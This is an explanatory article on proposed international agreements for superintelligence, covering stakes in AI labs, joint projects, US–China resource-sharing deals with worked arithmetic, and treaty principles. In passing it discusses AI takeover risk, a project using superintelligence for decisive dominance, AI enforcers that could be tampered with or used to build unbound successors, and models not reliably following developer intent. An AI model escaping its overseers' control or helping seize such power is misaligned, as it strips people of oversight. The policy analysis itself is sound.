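# International agreements on principles for superintelligence and shared oversight of leading AI labs

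## What is being proposed, and who would be party to it?

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all of them operate under United States or Chinese law. Most other countries use these models but have little say in how the companies build them. Researchers, and lately some governments, have proposed international agreements that would change this. Some would set principles for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone has built it. Others would let states pay for a say in how one company, or one joint project, builds it.

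In most proposals in the second group, a state without a leading AI company supplies something that such a company or its government needs: money, data centres, chips or diplomatic support. In return, the state receives commitments on safety, a right to look inside the company, a share of certain decisions, or guaranteed use of the finished models. In an essay on middle powers for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson sketches a version in which America's allies keep supplying it with advanced chips and America keeps giving them access to its best AI.

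### The lab, its host and the partner

Such a bargain can involve a lab, a host government and a partner government. A leading lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The host government, at present mainly the United States, has legal authority over the lab. A partner government contributes money or other inputs to a lab or project under another state's authority. The most likely partners are middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading lab, such as the United Kingdom, Japan or Germany. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines the group by its lack of a frontier developer. Such a state cannot regulate a model when a company creates it, but it can still influence how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate about it.

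In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out what each party controls. The lab decides which products to develop, who to sell them to, what to charge and how to limit their use. The host government can block a line of development, forbid a sale, and impose security rules against espionage. It can also help the lab by granting subsidies and tax breaks or by hindering its competitors. Other governments have weaker tools. They can buy shares and vote them, regulate AI products within their own borders, press the host through diplomacy, and invoke whatever international agreements exist. If the lab is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a public mission, Bostrom thinks they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. If the lab has put data centres on their territory, they may be able to seize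 them as a last resort.

Because of this division of powers, a deal with a lab alone gives a government less security than it appears to. The British government could pay an American lab for guaranteed access to its models and a place in its safety reviews. Even if the lab kept every promise, Britain could still lose the access, because the US government can forbid the lab to export. The US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 and had lifted them by early July, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Labs also do not fully control their own release dates. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

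A deal that also binds the host government would have to limit how that government uses its legal power. Bostrom lists three suitable pledges for the host: not to nationalise the lab, not to single it out for punitive taxes, and not to force foreign shareholders to sell. Access and inspection would need separate promises, since a government can leave a company's ownership untouched and still forbid it to serve foreigners.

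The host government may also become a part-owner. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) relays press reports of talks in which OpenAI raised the idea of giving the US government 5% of its shares. Such a stake would increase the influence of a government that already regulates the company, but not the influence of partner governments.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher there, sets a higher bar. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, not only mental ones, more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. A system that matched a good lawyer at twice the lawyer's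 price would not qualify. Bostrom is mostly concerned with "transformative AI", roughly AGI capable enough that its full deployment could profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. These writers worry most about reaching it through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. As an example of the scale, MacAskill suggests that algorithms might improve so much within a year that a developer could get the same result with a hundred-thousandth of the computing. Elsewhere he uses the term more broadly, for a general speed-up of technology comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution but perhaps lasting only months or a few years.

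Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Its cost is the main reason so few countries have a leading lab. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computation to train GPT-4 than to train GPT-2. He wrote that another jump of that size was possible by 2030, and that it would take tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power (which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. MacAskill more recently extrapolated that the largest single training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

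Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for its training. A model specification is a document stating how a model is meant to behave and whose instructions it follows. If a specification required a model to obey the company's chief executive in every dispute, the chief executive would hold whatever power the model conferred, and a foreign government with shares in the company might hold very little of it.

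### Why states fear being left out

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes research and interviews on AI risk, that most countries take on all the risks of AI as it passes through their societies and collect few of the benefits, the reverse of what policy usually aims for. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that AI built elsewhere can still empower criminals in Britain and compete with British industries, while Washington can "withdraw our access to frontier AI at a few hours' notice". Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence on American soil, and suggests the United States might end up producing 99% of world output, though he offers the figure as an illustration and has no model behind it.

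There is a reasonable case for less alarm, part of which Davidson makes himself. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert know-how and trusted brands to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the gains, and competition between labs selling similar models may lower prices. On this view, a middle power could prosper without a vote in any lab as long as it could keep buying access, but the host government can cut that access off.

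The obvious alternative is to build a rival lab. Leicht estimates that a joint venture by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of the interview. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that. But their finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative project with no business case, under the threat of American coercion, and Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. That leaves most middle powers seeking influence over a lab they don't own.

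### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar present an extreme version of the fear of exclusion. They argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone intending to create one.

The argument assumes that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, has a solution. The project then has to choose a model specification for its AGI. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority to interpret unclear parts of the specification and to decide on changes. A board with that authority controls the AGI and, by default, the more advanced systems that the AGI helps to build.

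If there were also a large intelligence explosion, the project would quickly become the only one with superintelligence. Unless other states acted fast, its lead could become what the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. In the paper's scenarios, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop rival projects by sabotage or persuasion. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but that would be its own decision, and the rest of the world would have to wait for it.

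They say the likelihood of this depends on how fast capabilities improve, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage it without outsiders. The last condition, concentration, looks the most doubtful for now. Belfield points out that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in the AI chip supply chain, and MacAskill counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the countries essential to it. A project that must keep ordering new equipment from abroad gives its suppliers leverage. But if most of the gains came from better algorithms running on existing chips, the suppliers would lose that leverage early and might not notice until it was gone.

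MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the kind of organisation least likely to reach this position, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. A government-led project would not face that check, but other states could still threaten war or withhold chip-making components until they received the weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain in this way because it would have more power and fewer potential adversaries.

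Partner governments want contracts with private labs in case a lab nears superintelligence, but that is also when the lab's host government has the strongest reason to step in, so the contracts are least secure then. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the host to intervene, and they expect the resulting project to be hasty and to leave other countries out. They would prefer a coalition of democracies to set up a project beforehand, under interim rules. By their own reasoning, a coalition is harder for outsiders to check, so their proposal somewhat raises the odds of a world government. But they argue that it lowers the odds of a dictatorial one, since the other members could oppose any government that turned authoritarian.

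The note's claims are tentative. It calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely but says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be, only that the extreme case cannot be ruled out. It describes its list of things a project might do with superintelligence as speculative. It also argues that the scenario makes a multilateral project more desirable than it would otherwise be, but does not recommend one all things considered. The note belongs to a line of research that Forethought has published as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue. It is best read as a reason for states to take precautions against a possible outcome, and it does not estimate how much precaution is justified.

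### Four kinds of proposal

The least demanding proposal is a treaty on principles, in which many governments accept common rules without changing who owns the labs. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for something like this on 30 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control of AI. States have yet to agree to it. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an international forum on regulatory standards led by the United States, the main host of the leading labs.

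MacAskill proposes a more ambitious treaty plan in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, another note for Forethought. The United States would commit now to a one-month pause in frontier AI development, to begin when a panel of experts judges that an intelligence explosion is starting. Countries that verifiably paused as well could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on subjects from new weapons to resources in space. The convention is only a proposal so far, and MacAskill concedes that the United States would probably still be in charge.

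Buying a stake in a lab is the proposal closest to present practice. Under Bostrom's model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments and their sovereign wealth funds, perhaps with a 20% limit for any single country. He regards today's private labs with outside investors as a rough approximation of this model, but the host government's promise not to expropriate investors is still only a proposal. Davidson suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions in the labs in exchange for guaranteed access, or make a compute-for-access deal, in which a country hosts a lab's data centres in return for guaranteed use of its best models.

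In a jointly owned project, governments would share control of the enterprise that builds AGI. Belfield proposes an American-led partnership of allied states and companies to carry out the largest training runs together. MacAskill's plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core arrangement, in which the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and its partners would have real influence over a small number of important ones. Neither project exists. Both would require far more of the host government than a shareholding does, because it would have to accept foreign votes on matters it could otherwise settle alone.

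The remaining kind of proposal is a deal between rival powers, above all the United States and China. Each main party already hosts AI labs, so it doesn't need to bargain for a place in the deal, and it can offer to restrain its own labs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a deal but does not predict one, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides a draft text for another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a deal to divide the gains, in which the two powers would fix their shares of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take nearly everything. These deals also exist only on paper, and no higher authority could enforce them. Some would include middle powers. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the AI 2040 plan would start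 with the United States and China and later include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

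## Why agree before superintelligence exists?

Governments are often wise to delay large, lasting decisions until they know more. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Forethought argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning before it strikes, but nobody will sell the policy once the house has burned down.

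Two states racing towards superintelligence could insure each other in a similar way. If each might end up with nearly all future resources or almost none, both may prefer a guaranteed share. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs insurance, and the other has little left to offer.

### A guaranteed share or a gamble

How much the two states gain depends on how much more they value a large share than a small one. The illustrative arithmetic below uses made-up numbers and is simpler than Forethought's model.

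Suppose a state values a share x of all future resources at √x, where x is between 0 and 1. A quarter of everything is then worth half as much to it as the whole, and each equal addition to its share adds less value than the one before. Economists call such a state risk-averse. Without a deal, the first state wins everything with probability p and the second does with probability 1 − p.

The gamble gives the first state an expected value of p × √1 + (1 − p) × √0, which is p. A guaranteed share of p² would be worth exactly as much to it, since the square root of p² is p. It should therefore accept any guaranteed share larger than p². By the same reasoning, the second state should accept any share larger than (1 − p)². These two minimum shares don't use up all the resources:

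1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

The remainder is the surplus from a deal. The two states can divide it however they like and both still do better than by gambling. At even odds, each needs only a quarter of all future resources, so the surplus is half. At p = 0.9, the favourite needs at least 81% and the underdog at least 1%, which leaves a surplus of 18%. At p = 1 there is no surplus, because the favourite has no risk to insure against.

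Forethought gives a more extreme example, in which the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both states value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much to each state as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts (square root) | Least the underdog accepts (square root) | Surplus (square root) | Surplus (Forethought's model) |
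|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% | 8.8% |

In both models, the surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, but its size depends heavily on how strongly states dislike risk. With square-root values, the favourite would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 71%, compared with about 92% in Forethought's model.

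The insurance argument fails if the states are not risk-averse at all. If each state values a share of size x at exactly x, so that twice as much is twice as good, the first demands p and the second demands 1 − p. These demands add up to the whole, whatever the odds. A deal can then benefit both sides only if the contest itself would use up or destroy something of value.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two parties can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. If they are indifferent to risk, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. The surplus from a deal is the $40 they save by not fighting. Fearon also notes that risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals, and would create one even if fighting cost nothing. A race to superintelligence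 would be expensive and might lead to war, so even governments that are indifferent to risk could probably gain from a deal.

A government that liked taking risks would demand a larger share. If it valued a share x at x², it would want about 71% of the total to give up an even chance of winning everything. Two such governments could not agree, because their demands would add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had preferences like this, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

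By the same arithmetic, most middle powers' chances of winning the race give them little bargaining power. A state with a 1% chance would settle for a ten-thousandth of future resources, but the favourite gains very little by insuring against such a weak rival, and the whole surplus from a deal is about 2% of those resources. Such a state needs something else to offer, such as money, chips or sites for data centres.

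### What waiting costs

On average, the states lose surplus by waiting to see whether the odds become more even. If both sides reason well from the same information, today's odds are already their best guess of tomorrow's. News will move the odds one way or the other, and the surplus lost if they become less even is greater than the surplus gained if they become more even.

If the favourite in the square-root example has a 70% chance of winning, the surplus is 42% now. Suppose that after next year's news, that chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The surplus would be 50% in the first case and 18% in the second, which averages 34%.

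In Forethought's model, the underdog wants to sign early, while the favourite has some reason to hold out for better terms. But the underdog can offer the favourite part of the surplus that delay would destroy, which would make signing at once better for both.

This reasoning assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. In the square-root example, if each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand 64% of everything, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon explains that talking may not resolve such a disagreement, because states have private information about their own strength and reasons to exaggerate or conceal it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence on both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe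 Japan if it said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

AI makes this problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but can hardly tell which algorithms are running inside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments may have the best chance of agreeing on the odds before either has a secret breakthrough that makes it confident.

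### Why the winner might not pay

Unlike an insurer, which a homeowner can sue, a state that has just gained a decisive strategic advantage is beyond the power of any court. It would also have little selfish reason to hand over half of what it had won.

Fearon calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Both states would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. His main example is a shift in power. Suppose state A is growing stronger, but state B could still do it serious damage. A would gladly promise to behave moderately in future if B did not attack now. But once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to give way. B can foresee this, so it has little reason to trust A's promise and may do better to attack at once. This can happen even if neither side misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. B fears the peace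 terms it would later have to accept, and may not even expect A to attack.

Fearon gives an exact condition for when B attacks. Let A's chance of winning a war be p₁ now and p₂ in every later period. Let c be the cost of war to B, and let δ be the value that both states put on the next period relative to the present one. B attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance rises from 50% to 90% and δ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.31, and B attacks unless the damage it would suffer from war is worth more than 31 times what is at stake in a single period, or roughly three times the value of everything at stake in all periods. A large and permanent shift in power therefore creates a very strong motive for preventive war, although a nuclear war might well be destructive enough to outweigh it.

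States have faced milder versions of this problem before. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once its army had grown. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to extract more concessions. The two countries went to war, though both clearly wanted to avoid it.

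Superintelligence could make the shift far larger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Countries that break treaties usually risk losing trade and military cooperation, but a country with that advantage could do without both. A deal between a partner government and the country hosting a leading lab has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The partner supplies money or data centres first, and the host has to provide the promised access later, when it may no longer need the partner.

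States that expect each other to break an agreement would be more likely to sign nothing and keep racing than to go to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They think a state protecting its monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to start one than a state trying to stop a monopoly from forming.

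A deal can be worth accepting even if the other side might break it. Suppose a state gives up an even chance of winning everything in return for a promised half, and gets nothing if the other side cheats. If the value it places on an outcome is the square root of its share, it should accept when it thinks the promise has more than about a 71% chance of holding. With the numbers in Forethought's model, the threshold is about 54%. Even that level of confidence may be hard to reach for the most ambitious deals.

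### How complete would the victory be?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would allow any state to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and he extends the argument to superintelligence. To dominate, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A state worried about missile defences could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its adversary's territory. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

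If Fearon is right, the loser of the race keeps a substantial share of resources, and insurance is worth much less. Suppose the winner ends up with three quarters of all resources and the loser with one quarter. If the odds are even and each side values resources by their square root, the surplus from a deal is about 7% of all resources, down from 50% when the winner takes everything. But a loser that can still destroy the winner's cities can punish it for cheating, so the winner is hardest to hold to its promise when its victory is complete, which is also when insurance is worth most.

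Fearon's argument is limited here because it mainly concerns one state seizing territory from another or coercing it over vital interests. A richer state might be able to claim unclaimed resources, such as those in space, without invading anyone. Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have to rely on an ally's.

### Could anything hold the winner to the bargain?

Forethought suggests several remedies, including turning a single large promise into many small ones. The two powers would grow in proportion to each other, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. Neither would gain by cheating as long as each could see the other's strength, no single breach could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. The American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arsenals relied on similar reasoning. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted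 defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain by breaking the agreement.

The difficult condition to meet is that no single breach be decisive. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings can't make them cooperate, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate later. In an intelligence explosion, a few months of secret progress might be just as decisive. Forethought concedes that a state might assemble the key technologies in secret and that the balance could be too fragile.

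The states could also make a shorter-term deal, perhaps covering only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and renegotiate shortly before it expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side is much stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will favor that side, and much of the insurance will be lost. Both sides might also start racing again as the expiry date approaches.

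A different remedy is for each state to bind itself in advance. It could give AI systems the authority to enforce the deal against its own government, for instance by damaging the state's assets if the government cheats. Rendall and colleagues also mention binding commitments among the ways AGI might help states cooperate.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a narrower promise: that the United States would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They find that most ordinary ways of showing good faith work badly. Making a large sacrifice now proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to avoid being attacked before it had won. Damage to the country's reputation might not deter it later either, since a dominant state needs other states less and its voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary.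 A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The government's intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because power changed the existing ones.

Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements under which a state would forfeit valuable assets if it cheated, but they call these speculative and politically remote. A state might also use an AI system bound by the deal to build a successor that was not. In the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain the advantage and will want to use it against them, Patell and Guest think a credible promise would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Rivals who are unsure on either point need less reassurance, which makes a credible promise easier, so an early start helps here too.

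Another of Forethought's remedies is a military force, built jointly by the United States and China and controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to discipline great powers would also have been the most valuable thing for one of them to capture. Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be easy to check and hard to tamper with. This assumes a great deal, since Patell and Guest point out that developers still can't reliably make AI systems refuse certain requests.

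The two powers could also merge some of their activities, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that neither could easily do without the other. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both governments back a single lab. If neither government had a separate lead, no winner would have to share the gains afterwards. But the two governments would still have to agree on who controlled the lab and trust each other not to run another one in secret.

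All the remedies that rely on AI have a timing problem. States stand to gain the most from a deal now, when they have only ordinary treaties to enforce it. If AI-based enforcement ever works, it may arrive when each side's odds are already becoming clear, and Forethought accepts that any system used early would be relatively untested. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether a large power-sharing deal is possible, though "more hopeful than not".

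### Other things the parties don't know

States and individuals may also be uncertain about how large future resources will be. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will either both receive 100 units or both receive 10, with equal probability. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it, so they agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if they turn out rich, and she will give him 8 if they turn out poor. Annie's expected total rises from 55 units to 66. Bob gets less on average, but he now values his prospects as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units or so, up from 31.6, because they are less risky.

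The remaining kind of uncertainty is moral. Someone who would care much more about having resources if a certain ethical theory were true could agree to receive more if it is true and give up resources if it is false. The parties would need an arbiter they both trusted, and Forethought suggests that a future AI model could fill that role. These examples mostly involve individuals, who can go to court, but Forethought doubts that common-law courts would enforce many contracts over wealth that doesn't yet exist.

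### The case against deciding early

The main objection to agreeing early is that people would be making enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought takes this seriously. The worry is that the parties will later see that their reasoning was bad from the start. Merely regretting the outcome, as someone who loses a bet might, would not be a reason to avoid an agreement. Most societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, for much the same reason that early agreements are worrying.

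Pressure makes such mistakes more likely. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought uses the case as a warning about individuals, but a government short of money or under military threat could sell its country's future claims just as cheaply. The weaker its position, the worse its terms are likely to be, which is a reason to avoid bargaining in a crisis and to bargain before one side is far ahead.

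A state's promise also binds citizens born decades later, who would live with a division of resources they had no part in choosing, perhaps one accepted for reasons they find absurd. Refusing a deal affects later generations too, since the descendants of the losing side could inherit almost nothing. Countries left out of a deal could also object. Forethought's basic case for voluntary deals is that every party gains by its own standards and nobody else is hurt. But if two great powers divided all future resources between them, other countries would have no share, even though they might be no worse off than under a single winner.

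Forethought proposes some safeguards. The parties might have to show they understood the deal, or they could agree to let a future AI model cancel it if it was plainly unwise when they made it. A society could also cap how much anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim.

A modest deal would give states much of the benefit of an equal split. In the square-root example with even odds, the two states might agree only that the winner will leave the loser a tenth of everything. Each state would then value its prospects as much as a guaranteed 40%, compared with 25% with no deal and 50% under an equal split. The winner would also have less to gain by breaking this deal than by breaking an agreement to split equally.

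A right to cancel is riskier between states than between individuals. It protects both sides from a foolish agreement, but it also gives the eventual winner a respectable excuse for not doing what it promised.

Forethought concludes that the case for "enabling at least some early deals" is "surprisingly strong", even for readers who think it is generally important to prevent early lock-in and delay major decisions. Early deals here are those that depend specifically on early uncertainty. Forethought is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers, which it also considers the least tractable kind of deal. It tentatively recommends allowing at least a small subset of deals, those with the greatest benefits from an impartial point of view.

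*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarised the argument on an online forum, where some readers drew other conclusions. MichaelDickens replied that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. OscarD preferred a single superintelligence that the two countries would design together. Each government presumably believes that fair moral reflection would vindicate its own values, so each might expect to benefit from such a project. Although overconfidence about winning a race makes agreement harder, overconfidence in their own values could make the two governments more willing to agree to this project.

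Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that states might agree now only on the general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them later. That would reduce the risk of locking in a mistake. But the later interpreters might include a victorious state with a strong incentive to read the principles narrowly, so the principles would have to be specific enough to limit what it could claim.

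## What principles could states agree on for the time after superintelligence?

States can't enforce a principle unless they can tell when somebody has broken it. Most of the principles proposed so far are closer to a promise that humans will keep control of AI than to a specific limit on the computing used to train a model. The promise is easier to sign, because a government could do almost anything and still claim to have kept it, whereas inspectors could catch a government exceeding the limit.

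Many of the principles states could agree on appear in two of MacAskill's notes for Forethought: a plain-English draft treaty for his joint AGI project, and the agenda of his proposed convention on the intelligence explosion. These principles overlap with the "grand challenges" listed in an earlier paper, *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which include new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve.

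### Six candidate principles

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members of the project would promise not to use AI to violate any country's national sovereignty. The UN Charter already prohibits most uses of force between states, so the new promise matters mostly for acts that fall short of force, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres or using AI to sway its elections. The draft doesn't specify which of these acts count as violations. A list of forbidden acts would make the promise more useful, because it would be clearer when a member had broken it. Among outside countries, the promise covers only those "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. The members decide which countries are in good standing, so the states bound by the promise could vote to end a country's protection.

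The draft also promises those countries "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". MacAskill's examples include deuterium from seawater as fuel for fusion, ocean surface for solar panels, and solar power in space. Nobody could prove a breach of this promise, because it contains no number. Elsewhere the draft does give a number: it reserves 10% of the project's shares for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally among countries and half by population. If 100 countries with a total of four billion people qualified, a country of 4 million people would get 0.055% of the project and a country of 400 million would get 0.55%, so the small country would get ten times as much per person. Large countries might well object to that, and small ones to a division purely by population. It may be easier to agree on a temporary ban on claiming space resources, which MacAskill also suggests,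 because any claim would break the ban and states could argue about shares later.

The draft would also limit the model specification to prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the project published the specification, anyone could check whether it gave one leader the final say, but checking that the model follows it is much harder. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that no known method can guarantee that a model will always do what its developers want. A developer could therefore break the rule by accident, or break it on purpose and call it an accident. No government would buy military AI that was neutral between it and its enemies, so a rule for all AI systems would probably have to forbid loyalty to a person but allow loyalty to a state's lawful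 institutions.

That distinction matters for protecting democracy. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and police to cooperate, and they can refuse. Once machines can do their jobs, the leader no longer needs them, and if machines do most other work too, citizens can't resist by going on strike. MacAskill's agenda includes measures to protect democracy in this situation and to give people economic power when their labour no longer provides it, but he doesn't specify them. States might require several separate authorities to approve any use of automated forces at home, or require the forces to be designed to reject illegal orders. China, one of the countries MacAskill most wants at the convention, is unlikely to sign a treaty to protect democracy. It might sign a narrower ban on using automated forces to seize power, since authoritarian leaders fear coups too, but that ban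 would protect dictatorships as well as democracies.

MacAskill points to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as agreements that worked better than grand designs for world order. Their drafters knew which weapons they were covering, but a treaty for the intelligence explosion would have to cover weapons nobody has thought of yet, as well as very advanced surveillance and persuasion, which inspectors can't count like missiles. It could define forbidden weapons by their effects, or require states to declare any new type before deploying it. The draft treaty requires the project's models to be unable to help rogue actors develop new biological weapons. That would restrain terrorists and criminals more than the governments that own the project.

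Digital minds are the least developed of these subjects. MacAskill proposes that states decide what rights, if any, digital beings should have, and which kinds of AI people may create. Scientists have no agreed test for whether an AI system is sentient, so states could not yet specify which systems a treaty on rights would cover. A rule on creation could work without such a test, for instance by banning the mass copying of any system that an independent panel thinks might be sentient. Digital minds also show why MacAskill wants to negotiate all these subjects together. If digital beings could vote, whoever could copy them most cheaply could win elections, so a treaty giving them generous rights might undo a treaty on democracy.

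The draft's clearest promise is a limit on training, which is not one of these six subjects. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model could not automate much AI research. This promise is clear because others could prove that a government had broken it on a particular day. The limit would still go out of date as algorithms improved, so the draft lets the project change it.

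### A convention when the explosion begins

MacAskill would leave most of the details until more is known. Governments would first agree on benchmarks for the threshold that triggers his plan, which could include AI test scores, investment in AI and figures for the wider economy. These would only be guidelines, and a panel of leading experts would decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

The panel should act before there is a serious risk of AI takeover, and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer threaten it by stealing its model weights, withholding equipment or, in the extreme case, using nuclear weapons. But it should wait until political leaders can see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and until AI is good enough to help them decide how to respond.

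Some possible benchmarks already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the British institute's letter, cites Anthropic's figure that AI now leads 26% of the company's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that this has made models improve about twice as fast.

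These figures don't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for AI research that needs no human intervention, and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson discusses how to distinguish it from routine AI development. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is already time for MacAskill's convention.

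The one-month American pause would begin once the panel had ruled. Other countries could send delegates only if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights. MacAskill mainly has in mind China and some European countries. The delegates would spend the month drafting treaties on the subjects above and on AI development itself. They might slow AI development indirectly, for instance by restricting energy use, and they could extend the pause if they needed more time.

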